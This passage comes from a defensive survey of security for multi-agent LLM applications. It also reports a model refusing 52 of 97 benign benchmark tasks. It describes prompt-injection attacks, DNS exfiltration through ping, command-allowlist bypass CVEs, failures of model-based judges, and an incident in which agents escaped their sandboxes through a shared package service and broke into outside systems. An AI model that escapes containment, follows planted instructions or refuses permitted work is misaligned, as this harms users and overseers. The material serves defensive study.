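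The 1.0% figure comes from a setting where the approver accepted everything, so the solver's check blocked no expansion and the protection came from the quality of the rules the model wrote. The result is impressive in that even a careless user was fairly safe, but it doesn't test the mathematical guarantee, which applies only between approvals. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the related objection that planted text in a tool's result could lead an update to loosen the policy. The approval step prevents this only if the approver refuses bad requests. Three kinds of adaptive attack raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval, but the main tests used a 2024 model.

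Progent also leaves out attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The equivalent in the valve comparison is a page that persuades the agents to recommend Corrin, and no rule about tools would stop it. Shi and colleagues also allowed harmless-looking, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. A research application can't safely do the same with a tool that fetches web pages, because each request sends an address to someone else's server.

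### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files, commands and network connections that someone outside the environment has permitted. An outbound allowlist names the permitted network destinations and blocks all others. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) recommend that agents start with no permitted destinations. For each task, a trusted authority would grant a revocable permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

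An allowlist stops an agent from contacting an unknown server, but Tran and colleagues point out that it can't stop the agent from sharing too much with an approved one. Many approved domains also serve thousands of unrelated customers. If the allowlist includes a document-sharing site because the firm uses it, an agent may be able to upload a report to Corrin's account there. The firewall can check that the domain is approved but may not be able to identify the account.

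Data can even leave without a successful connection. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the agent followed instructions hidden in a code file to read secret keys and then run `ping`. This command tests whether another machine responds, and the agent could run it without asking for approval. Before `ping` contacts a machine by name, the computer has to look up its address, and the lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. The agent put the secrets into the name, so the lookup itself delivered them to the attacker.

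An approved service can also act as a relay. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes during internal tests with some safeguards switched off. They could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and they used it to pass messages between sandboxes and make requests to the internet. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

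Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the sandbox was incomplete because the package service could do things for the agents that they weren't allowed to do themselves. They disagree with some people's conclusion that sandboxes won't contain capable models. Their explanation is convincing, but it came after the failure. Finding every such service beforehand is much harder, and they acknowledge that complete containment is difficult to build and check. A developer can make the job easier by limiting a sandbox to very few services.

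The six agents in the valve application don't run code, so network limits matter more for them than file limits. If the developer later gives the Writer a tool that runs code to draw charts, the code should run in a sandbox with no network access. The Frontier Model Forum describes a measure some developers have adopted that would be useful for the Reader. It prevents an agent from automatically opening an address that isn't already in a public index. An address with an employee's details written into it, as in ShadowLeak, wouldn't normally be in such an index.

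### Permissions for the six agents

The table applies the four kinds of scope to the analyst's request. The lifetimes are examples that suit a run of less than an hour.

| Agent | Tools and arguments | Data its credentials open | Destinations | Token lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Call the five sub-agents; save and read its plan | This run's plan | None | Until the run ends, at most 60 minutes |
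| Searcher | Search, with text queries | None | The search provider | 15 minutes, renewable |
| Reader | Fetch pages at addresses the Searcher found; submit no data | None | The sites at those addresses | No token |
| Archivist | Read contracts with Aldane, Berrick and Corrin | Those contracts, if the analyst may see them | The contract store | 5 minutes |
| Writer | None | None | None | No token |
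| Sender | Email the finished report to the analyst | Permission to send from her account, but not to read it | The firm's mail server | 2 minutes, starting when the report is ready |

The software around the agents connects to the model provider, so that destination doesn't appear. Before any agent reads a web page, the same software limits the Archivist to the three suppliers the analyst named. Mail services usually offer permission to send with no limit on recipients, so the developer has to enforce the recipient in a small program between the Sender and the mail server. That program should hold the token.

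These permissions stop the attack with the false "verification desk", even though three agents have followed the planted text. When the misled Sender tries to copy the report to Corrin's address, the program in front of the mail server rejects the call because the recipient isn't the analyst. The Planner may look for another way to reach the desk, but the Reader can't submit data and only the Sender can send email.

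Corrin could still learn something about Berrick's price. Suppose it publishes ten pages of offers for Berrick's customers, one for each five-euro price band from 20 to 70 euros. The pages contain ordinary sales text and appear in public search results. The Searcher finds all ten, which is its limit for one supplier. The Planner already has the 41-euro figure from the Archivist, so it asks the Reader to open the offer for customers who pay between 40 and 45 euros.

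Every action is within the table's limits. The Reader fetches an address the Searcher found, submits no data and never sees the contract. But Corrin's server records which page the Reader opened. If Corrin can link the request to the firm, it learns Berrick's price to within five euros. A choice among *N* pages reveals up to log₂ *N* bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten pages, and another set of pages could narrow the range further.

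The gap is in the Planner's row. The Planner's credentials don't give it access to the contract store, but it receives the prices as text from the Archivist and can still direct the Reader. The developer could close this gap by following the order Meta suggests for its Rule of Two and removing the Searcher's and the Reader's network access before giving the Archivist its token.

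## Tool-call validation: checking an action before it runs

Tool-call validation checks a single proposed tool call after the model has written it and before any software runs it. The software can then run the call, block it or ask a person. The developer sets permissions before the run begins, and they cover every call an agent might make. The Sender may have permission to send email, but validation decides whether it should send this report to this address now.

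*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) writes the decision as a function, *V*(*P*, *S*, *a*), where *P* is the user's policy, *S* is the record of the run so far and *a* is the proposed action. The function returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown".

The record matters because a call that looks harmless can complete something the user ruled out. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

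### Complete mediation

Validation works only if every call must pass through it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation and listed it alongside least privilege in 1975. Instructing the Planner to have each email checked isn't enough, because planted text may lead it to ignore the instruction. The checking software must be the only component with the mail server credentials, so that the Planner can't send email without it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system built this way, in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorizes them. The paper doesn't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

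Exemptions made for convenience can undo complete mediation. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a second model replaces the user in approving risky actions. Edits to files inside the project folder skip this check because the user can review them later through version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 ambiguous infrastructure tasks. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the second model. In these cases, the agent edited a file to get an effect that the designers expected it to get by running a command, and every unsafe edit of this kind went through.

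Delegation can also weaken the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's brief in place of a user's message, so whatever the brief contains looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks each brief when the orchestrator hands it over, and can block it. It checks the sub-agent's actions again when the results come back, but then it only adds a warning. In the valve application, the validator should compare the Sender's call with what the analyst typed rather than with what the Planner wrote.

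### Six checks on two calls

The checks run roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most, ending with review by a person. To see what each one adds, suppose the developer has relaxed two limits. The Reader may now open any address on a site the Searcher found, and the Sender may write to people other than the analyst, because analysts sometimes share reports with consultants.

Corrin's site invites buyers to add their current terms to the page address to get a matching offer. The Planner decides to do this, and the Reader proposes a fetch with a 180-character query string, which is the part of an address after the question mark that passes text to the server. Later, the Sender proposes emailing the report to the fake "verification desk" from the forum thread. The table shows the results of all six checks for both calls, although real software could stop at the first block.

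| Check | Fetch with a long query string | Email to a new address |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and type | Pass: one argument, a valid address | Pass: recipient, subject and attachment present |
| Argument limits | Block: over the limit of 100 characters | Pass: one recipient, small attachment |
| Origin of each argument | Block: no search result contained the query string | Refer to the analyst: the recipient appears only in a forum post |
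| Consistency with the task | Pass: the analyst wants public information on Corrin | Refer to the analyst: she asked for the report herself |
| Rate and cost | Pass: third page from this site, out of ten allowed | Pass: second email, out of three allowed |
| Human approval | Not needed | The analyst decides |

The schema check compares the call with the tool's formal list of accepted arguments. It catches a missing value or an extra argument, such as a hidden second recipient. The software should also convert each argument to its final form at this stage, for instance by decoding an address. Otherwise, later checks may examine different text from what the tool receives.

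Argument limits restrict how much data a single call can carry, but they can't stop a small secret from leaking. Each character in a query string of letters and digits has 62 possible values, so 100 characters can carry 100 × log₂ 62, or nearly 600 bits. Berrick's price of 41 euros fits into two characters. The limit would also block some ordinary shop pages, which use long query strings for product filters.

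The origin check is stronger here. The validator compares the proposed address character by character with those the search provider returned. An exact copy may reveal which page the Reader chose, but it contains nothing an agent added. For the email, the validator looks for the recipient in the analyst's request and in the firm's directory. Exact matching works for addresses and account numbers but not for prose, which needs software that tracks where text came from as it passes from agent to agent.

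Values that an agent guessed also fail the origin check. Anthropic describes a case where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That job might have belonged to someone else.

The next check is whether the user asked for the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the task. Auto mode's rules treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under those rules, "can we fix this?" is a question and doesn't authorize a repair. A verification step would fail this check because the analyst never asked for one, even though it relates to the valve comparison. Applying the same check to fetches would make the Reader useless, since the analyst named no pages and an agent chooses almost every fetch. A developer can require explicit consent for emails and only relevance for fetches.

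Rate and cost limits have to apply to the total number of calls across the whole application. If the agents spread Berrick's terms over 20 short query strings, each fetch stays within the length limit, and only the number of requests to one site is unusual.

### How lists of commands fail

The best-documented failures of fixed lists are in coding agents, because these agents run shell commands. A developer may give an agent an allowlist of commands that can run without approval or a deny-list of commands that must never run. Four entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, show how these lists fail.

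Before version 2.3, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran certain commands built into the shell even if they weren't on the allowlist and the user hadn't approved them, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*. An attacker could plant text that led the agent to use these commands to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. Docker explains that a developer might then approve an ordinary command, such as one that lists a project's branches, and it would run the attacker's code. The check did not cover every command, and the approved command no longer did what its text suggested. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), an attacker could get past the same allowlist in versions below 1.3 by nesting one command inside another.

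MS-Agent, an open-source framework, checked each command against a deny-list of dangerous patterns and blocked any match. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports, under CVE-2026-2256, that attackers could evade the patterns and run any command. A deny-list has to anticipate every form a dangerous command can take, including encoded versions and alternative syntax. The centre had received no patch or statement from the vendor when it published its note in March. It recommends strict allowlists and stronger isolation.

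Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, has a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside one folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) explains that the software could set that folder to a working directory the model had generated. The agent could therefore write files and run commands outside the folder where the user had started the session, anywhere the program itself had access. The sandbox's block on network access still worked. Version 0.39.0 fixed the flaw by basing the boundary on the user's starting folder. No limit on an agent should depend on a value the agent can write. In the valve application, a validator that read the list of approved recipients from the Planner's saved plan would have the same flaw.

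An allowlist is more reliable for the six valve agents than for a coding agent, because software can check each of the three arguments to `send_email`, whereas the effect of a shell command depends on its syntax and the state of the machine. A developer gains more by replacing a shell with a few narrow tools than by refining a list of allowed commands.

### Fixed rules and model-based judges

A fixed rule gives the same answer each time and takes almost no compute to run, and persuasive text can't change its result. But it covers only the cases its author foresaw, and nobody can list every way an analyst might authorize an email. A model-based judge is a second model that reads a proposed call and decides whether to allow it. It can interpret requests the rules don't cover, though it can misinterpret them.

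Auto mode's judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because planted text would arrive in them. Without those results, the judge can't tell whether a job number came from a database or the agent made it up, so other software has to check its origin.

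The judge works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. Only if the filter blocks a call does the model reason about it at length. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 calls by its own employees' agents, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data theft missed |
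|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the request didn't cover. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

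When dangerous calls are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless calls than dangerous ones. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a judge that blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and misses 17% of dangerous ones blocks nearly five harmless calls for each dangerous one it catches. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a block and tries another way. The software turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

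Later tests of the judge gave conflicting results. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside company ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The attacks had been optimized against an older model. Willison responded that he wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that less than three weeks after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three of five runs, and variants that worked in three and four of five. Those samples are too small to estimate the attacks' success rate, but they rule out a rate of zero.

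In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, counting those that never reached the judge. They chose tasks where the limits of the user's permission were unclear, so that figure doesn't describe everyday use. It suggests that a judge has little basis for a decision when the user has been vague, as the analyst was when she asked for "whatever is public".

A developer can combine the two methods by applying fixed rules first, then letting the judge block more calls but never overrule a rule. Auto mode mostly follows this order, except that it suspends users' broadest allow rules so that risky commands still reach the judge. It also has a category of "hard denies" that the judge should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders. A model still has to recognize which calls belong in that category, so this safeguard is less firm than a rule in software.

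### When planted text makes a step look necessary

In multi-agent applications, a judge can approve a harmful step because it appears to further the user's objective. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied defences such as LlamaFirewall, in which a model checks whether each call to an agent relates to the user's objective and is likely to further it. They got attacks past these checks even when advanced models did the judging. The standard is loose, and the judge sees only part of what led to each step. In the fake permission error that Triedman and colleagues used, for instance, running the file does seem to further the user's aim of reading it.

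Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness conflict here, because a judge strict enough to stop the imitated errors would also block some recoveries from real errors.

ControlValve replaces the loose standard with limits specific to the task. It generates a control-flow graph that defines which agents may run and in what order. It also generates contextual rules for each call to an agent, without needing examples of earlier attacks or tasks. It then enforces both, so each call must fit the graph and satisfy the rules that apply at that point.

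For the analyst's request, the graph could allow one call to the Sender, after the Writer has finished. A fake error in the middle of the research then couldn't trigger an email. The graph alone wouldn't stop an extra copy from going to the "verification desk", because the copy could go out in the one permitted call. Preventing that would take a contextual rule that only the analyst may receive the report. The graph and the rules have to exist before any agent reads a web page, or the page could influence them.

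### What happens when a reviewing agent fails

Some developers add an agent whose only job is to review what the others propose. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how much a pipeline depends on such a reviewer. In their LangGraph pipeline, a Supervisor, which is ordinary software, passes each task in turn to a Researcher, which retrieves documents; a Validator, which approves or rejects the task; and an Executor, which changes a real database of email records. The 60 tasks included 24 that the Executor should never carry out.

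A separate two-part authorization check backed up the Validator. The Executor required a signed token that could be used once, for one task, and a fixed program called a "policy oracle" independently checked whether the policy allowed the action. The researchers then attacked the pipeline in two ways. In "memory poisoning", they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. In "agent hijacking", they planted a false approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved.

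The evaluation measured the Validator's failures separately from harmful actions. The Judgment Bypass Rate is *N*_b / *N*_a, where *N*_a is the number of attacked trials with an unsafe task and *N*_b is the number of those trials in which the attack skipped or defeated the Validator's review. The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.

| Attack | Authorization check | Judgment bypass | Unsafe actions | Safe tasks blocked |
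|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the authorization check on, no unsafe task got through even though the Validator had failed completely. The 100% bypass rate was expected because the attack consisted of replacing the Validator. The lack of unsafe actions also needs careful interpretation, because in the main tests the oracle took its policy from the same labels that the researchers used for scoring. They repeated the attacks with a hand-written policy that never used the labels, and again no unsafe task got through, but that policy happened to agree with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment therefore shows that fixed software enforces a correct policy, but it doesn't show how hard it is to write one.

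The team then tested the token and the oracle separately against an attacker who held the secret key for signing tokens. The token alone gave no more protection than no check at all, because an attacker with the key can sign a forged approval. The oracle alone protected as well as both together. Tokens may still help against attackers without the key, but the team didn't test this.

False alarms remained a problem. The planted approval was so blatant that it led the Validator to reject about half of the safe tasks too. The authorization check couldn't fix this because it runs only after the Validator approves an action. Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model, which deletes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the text. This cut the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%.

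The Validator also approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks after the Observer removed the warning signs, and the oracle stopped all three. The Observer may be less successful against subtler planted text. The 49.1% figure varied so much between repetitions that its 95% interval runs from 28% to 70%.

### What a person can judge

Human approval is the last check, but people who see many requests approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Plans are easier to compare with what the user wanted, and they appear far less often than commands.

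Anthropic also had a research vendor replace one permission prompt in a coding session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. Developers at work may be more careful, since the testers knew the code wasn't their own and had little to lose. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default.

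Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, and gave each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
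| Also the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both prompts did equally badly, with 7 of 30 unsafe requests approved. Attacks are much rarer at work than in this study, so habituation would probably be worse there.

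Hossain and colleagues ran two small models with a software monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked both violations and unknown cases. The monitor alone reduced unsafe effects more than any of the prompts did. Runs with an unsafe effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The researchers suggest using the monitor for clear cases and sending unknown ones to people, with the missing evidence identified.

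An approval prompt is worth the interruption when an action is hard to undo, happens rarely and depends on something the person knows better than the software. A person can say whether she meant to involve a consultant, but she can't tell by looking at a command whether an environment variable has changed its meaning. In the valve application, the fetches need no prompts. The analyst could approve the list of topics at the start and any email to a new recipient at the end. Her approval should cover only the recipient and attachment on the screen, and the application should ask again if either changes.

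For the "verification desk", the prompt could read:

> You asked: "Email me the report." The Sender is about to email it to an address outside the firm. The address comes from a post on a maintenance forum. The report includes prices from the contract with Berrick.

The analyst can refuse that without security training, but software can write such a prompt only if it has recorded where the address and the prices came from.

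## Keeping instructions and data apart by design

An application that records where each value came from can also keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions. One model reads web pages but can't call tools, while a second model chooses the tool calls without seeing the pages. Text planted in a page may still fool the first model, but it can't add a tool call. This protection doesn't rely on any model to recognize an attack, unlike training and classifiers, which failed against adaptive attackers.

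### The dual-model pattern

The basic design comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison wanted an assistant that could use his private data and tools without obeying an email that told it to delete his other emails.

In his pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name, such as `$SUMMARY`, and passes only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model can then issue a call to email `$SUMMARY` to the analyst, and the software fills in the text when it makes the call. The name works much like a placeholder in a database command.

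The pattern protects the control flow but not the data flow. Suppose the analyst asks the application to send Berrick's current terms to Berrick's sales office, using the address it finds on the web. A forum post gives an address belonging to Corrin, and the quarantined model stores it as `$ADDRESS`. The privileged model emails the terms to `$ADDRESS` as planned, and Corrin receives them. Willison later acknowledged this kind of flaw and welcomed CaMeL as a way to fix it.

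### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any untrusted data at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
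3. When the program needs to understand some text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though they are records about data rather than permission tokens like Hardy's.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

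For a version of the analyst's request that covers only Berrick, the planning model could write:

```python
pages  = search_and_fetch("Berrick valves deliveries recalls finances")
news   = quarantined("Summarise deliveries, recalls and finances", pages)
terms  = read_contract("Berrick", ["unit price", "penalties"])
report = quarantined("Write a report with citations", [news, terms])
send_email(to="analyst", attachment=report)
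```

The interpreter would tag the variables like this:

| Variable | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `pages` | The web | Anyone |
| `news` | The web | Anyone |
| `terms` | The contract store | Purchasing staff |
| `report` | The web and the contract store | Purchasing staff |

A web page cannot add a sixth line to the program. If the policy for `send_email` requires the recipient to be one of the attachment's readers, the interpreter allows the last line because the analyst works in purchasing and is therefore one of them. The interpreter would refuse to send `terms` to the address from the forum post, so this check closes the gap in Willison's pattern.

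The planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so it needs a description of their format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to give every tool a full description of its output before CaMeL worked well in their tests. A developer can write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

### FIDES: labels that decide which calls to refuse

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed the idea more formally in a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

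FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. When a result draws on several pieces of data, it is trusted only if all of them are. Its readers are the people who may read every piece:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂

Anyone may read the forum thread, but only purchasing staff may read Berrick's price. A report that uses both is therefore untrusted, and only purchasing staff may read it.

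Nobody can reliably tell which part of a language model's context led to a particular answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in that context. Under this rule, a single forum post in an ordinary agent's context would make every later action untrusted. FIDES avoids this by moving a tool result into a variable whenever showing it would make the planning model's context less trusted. The planning model can still see the trusted parts of the result.

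Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. A developer can relax this for some arguments, since otherwise the Sender could never email a report based on the web. The second allows a call to send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The table applies both policies to four calls, with the relaxed rule for the text of an email:

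| Proposed call | Trusted decision? | Permitted recipients? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the report to the analyst, as she asked | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email it to the "verification desk" from the forum | No | No | Refused |
| Search for "Berrick valve 41 euros", from a plan made before reading | Yes | No: the search provider may not see the price | Refused |
| Delete a supplier record that a web page calls outdated | No | No data leaves | Refused |

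FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model answers only yes or no, and the planning model uses that answer to choose its next step. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't fit an instruction into it. The same method would let the Planner ask whether a regulator had reported a recall at Berrick, then look up the contract's penalties if the answer was yes.

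The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 injections succeeded, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening an untrusted variable and acting on it. The policies also had a large cost, even when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
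|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The average over the four columns falls from 84% for the ordinary agent without policies to 50% for FIDES. A stronger model can recover some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

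The zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so none of those attacks could come through a trusted field. A firm labeling its own data won't have a list of future attacks, so it could trust a field that an attacker later uses.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. FIDES runs between the agent and its tools and, according to Microsoft's documentation, checks policies before a sensitive tool runs. Developers can therefore use labels without writing the code to track them, but they still have to decide which sources to trust and who may read which data.

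### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL and FIDES try to protect agents with a wide range of tasks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend narrower agents, built so that untrusted input can't trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. They describe six patterns:

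| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any decision based on a result | A user's wording can lead to the wrong choice |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading | New steps partway through | Planted text changes the content of an email |
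| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form findings and comparisons between documents | A document gets itself a false "yes" |
| Dual-model | The planning model handles untrusted text only by name | The planner's own judgement of the text | A variable contains the wrong value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program didn't anticipate | Planted text changes the content of an email |
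| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to the user's exact wording | Retrieved data can still mislead the model |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply map-reduce to a product recommender, a task similar to the valve comparison. A separate model could read each review of Berrick and return a score from one to five, and ordinary software could calculate the median. One planted review would then have little effect on the result. But the analyst would get a number for each supplier instead of a report, and wouldn't learn about the leaking seals unless the output format had a field for them.

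### Multi-CaMeL: separate channels for instructions and data

Giving each agent its own CaMeL isn't enough, because an orchestrator can paste untrusted text into a sub-agent's brief. Multi-CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues developed, prevents this by splitting the brief in two. In the valve application, the Planner would call the Writer like this:

```python
report = writer(
    message="Write a four-page comparison from the findings provided",
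    variables={"findings": findings, "terms": terms}
)
```

The Writer's planning model receives only `message`. Its program can fetch the findings with a tool called `get_variable` and pass them to the Writer's quarantined model without exposing them to the planning model.

The interpreter enforces the separation, so it doesn't depend on the Planner following instructions. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, even if the firm trusts the tool. It also keeps each variable's tags as the variable passes between agents, so the Sender can apply the same policies to the contract prices as the Archivist does.

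This restores control-flow integrity for the whole application. The Planner's program depends only on the analyst's request and other trusted information, so each message in it, and the program each sub-agent writes in response, also depend only on trusted information. The argument covers applications where the agents form a tree. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and direct messages between sub-agents for later work.

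### Results and costs of multi-CaMeL

MultiAgentDojo divides the tools in AgentDojo among two to four sub-agents and adds an orchestrator. The researchers tested five models in three configurations, with 949 attacked cases for each combination:

| Attack success rate | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
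| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Almost all the measured improvement came from applying CaMeL to the individual agents. Multi-CaMeL then lowered the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%, a difference of about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all against two older models. The stronger reason to use multi-CaMeL is its guarantee.

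GPT-5.5's score of 0.0% without CaMeL doesn't show that the model is robust. The 949 cases combine 97 tasks with only 35 attacker goals, and two of the published examples wrap different goals in the same message. A model that recognizes that message could resist it every time and still fail against a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues give a similar warning about adaptive attacks. A model can also score low because it lacks ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have failed at some of the attackers' tasks too.

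The researchers measured the cost on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. These are the success rates on the 112 tasks that the available data made possible:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Total change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | −20.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | −8.0 |
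| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | −33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | −25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | −37.5 |

Each rate has a margin of error of about six to nine points. The stronger models' rates fell less, but the drop wasn't always small. On MultiAgentDojo's ordinary tasks, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 86.6% to 66.0%. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even though they contained no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

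Most failures occurred because the planning model had committed to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find the requested records and returned similar ones, such as those from a different period, and the program used them as if they were correct. In the valve comparison, the Archivist might return last year's contract without the Planner detecting the error.

One published run suggests that the success rates may be too high. The user asks for feedback on two people's websites, based on the agent's opinion of them. The planning model wrote compliments on one site's "clean design" into its program before any agent had opened the site, yet Peters-Gill and colleagues present the run as a completed task.

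These tests also ran without any security policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A developer who wants to protect Berrick's prices needs such policies, so the figures in the table underestimate the loss of utility.

### What the guarantee leaves out

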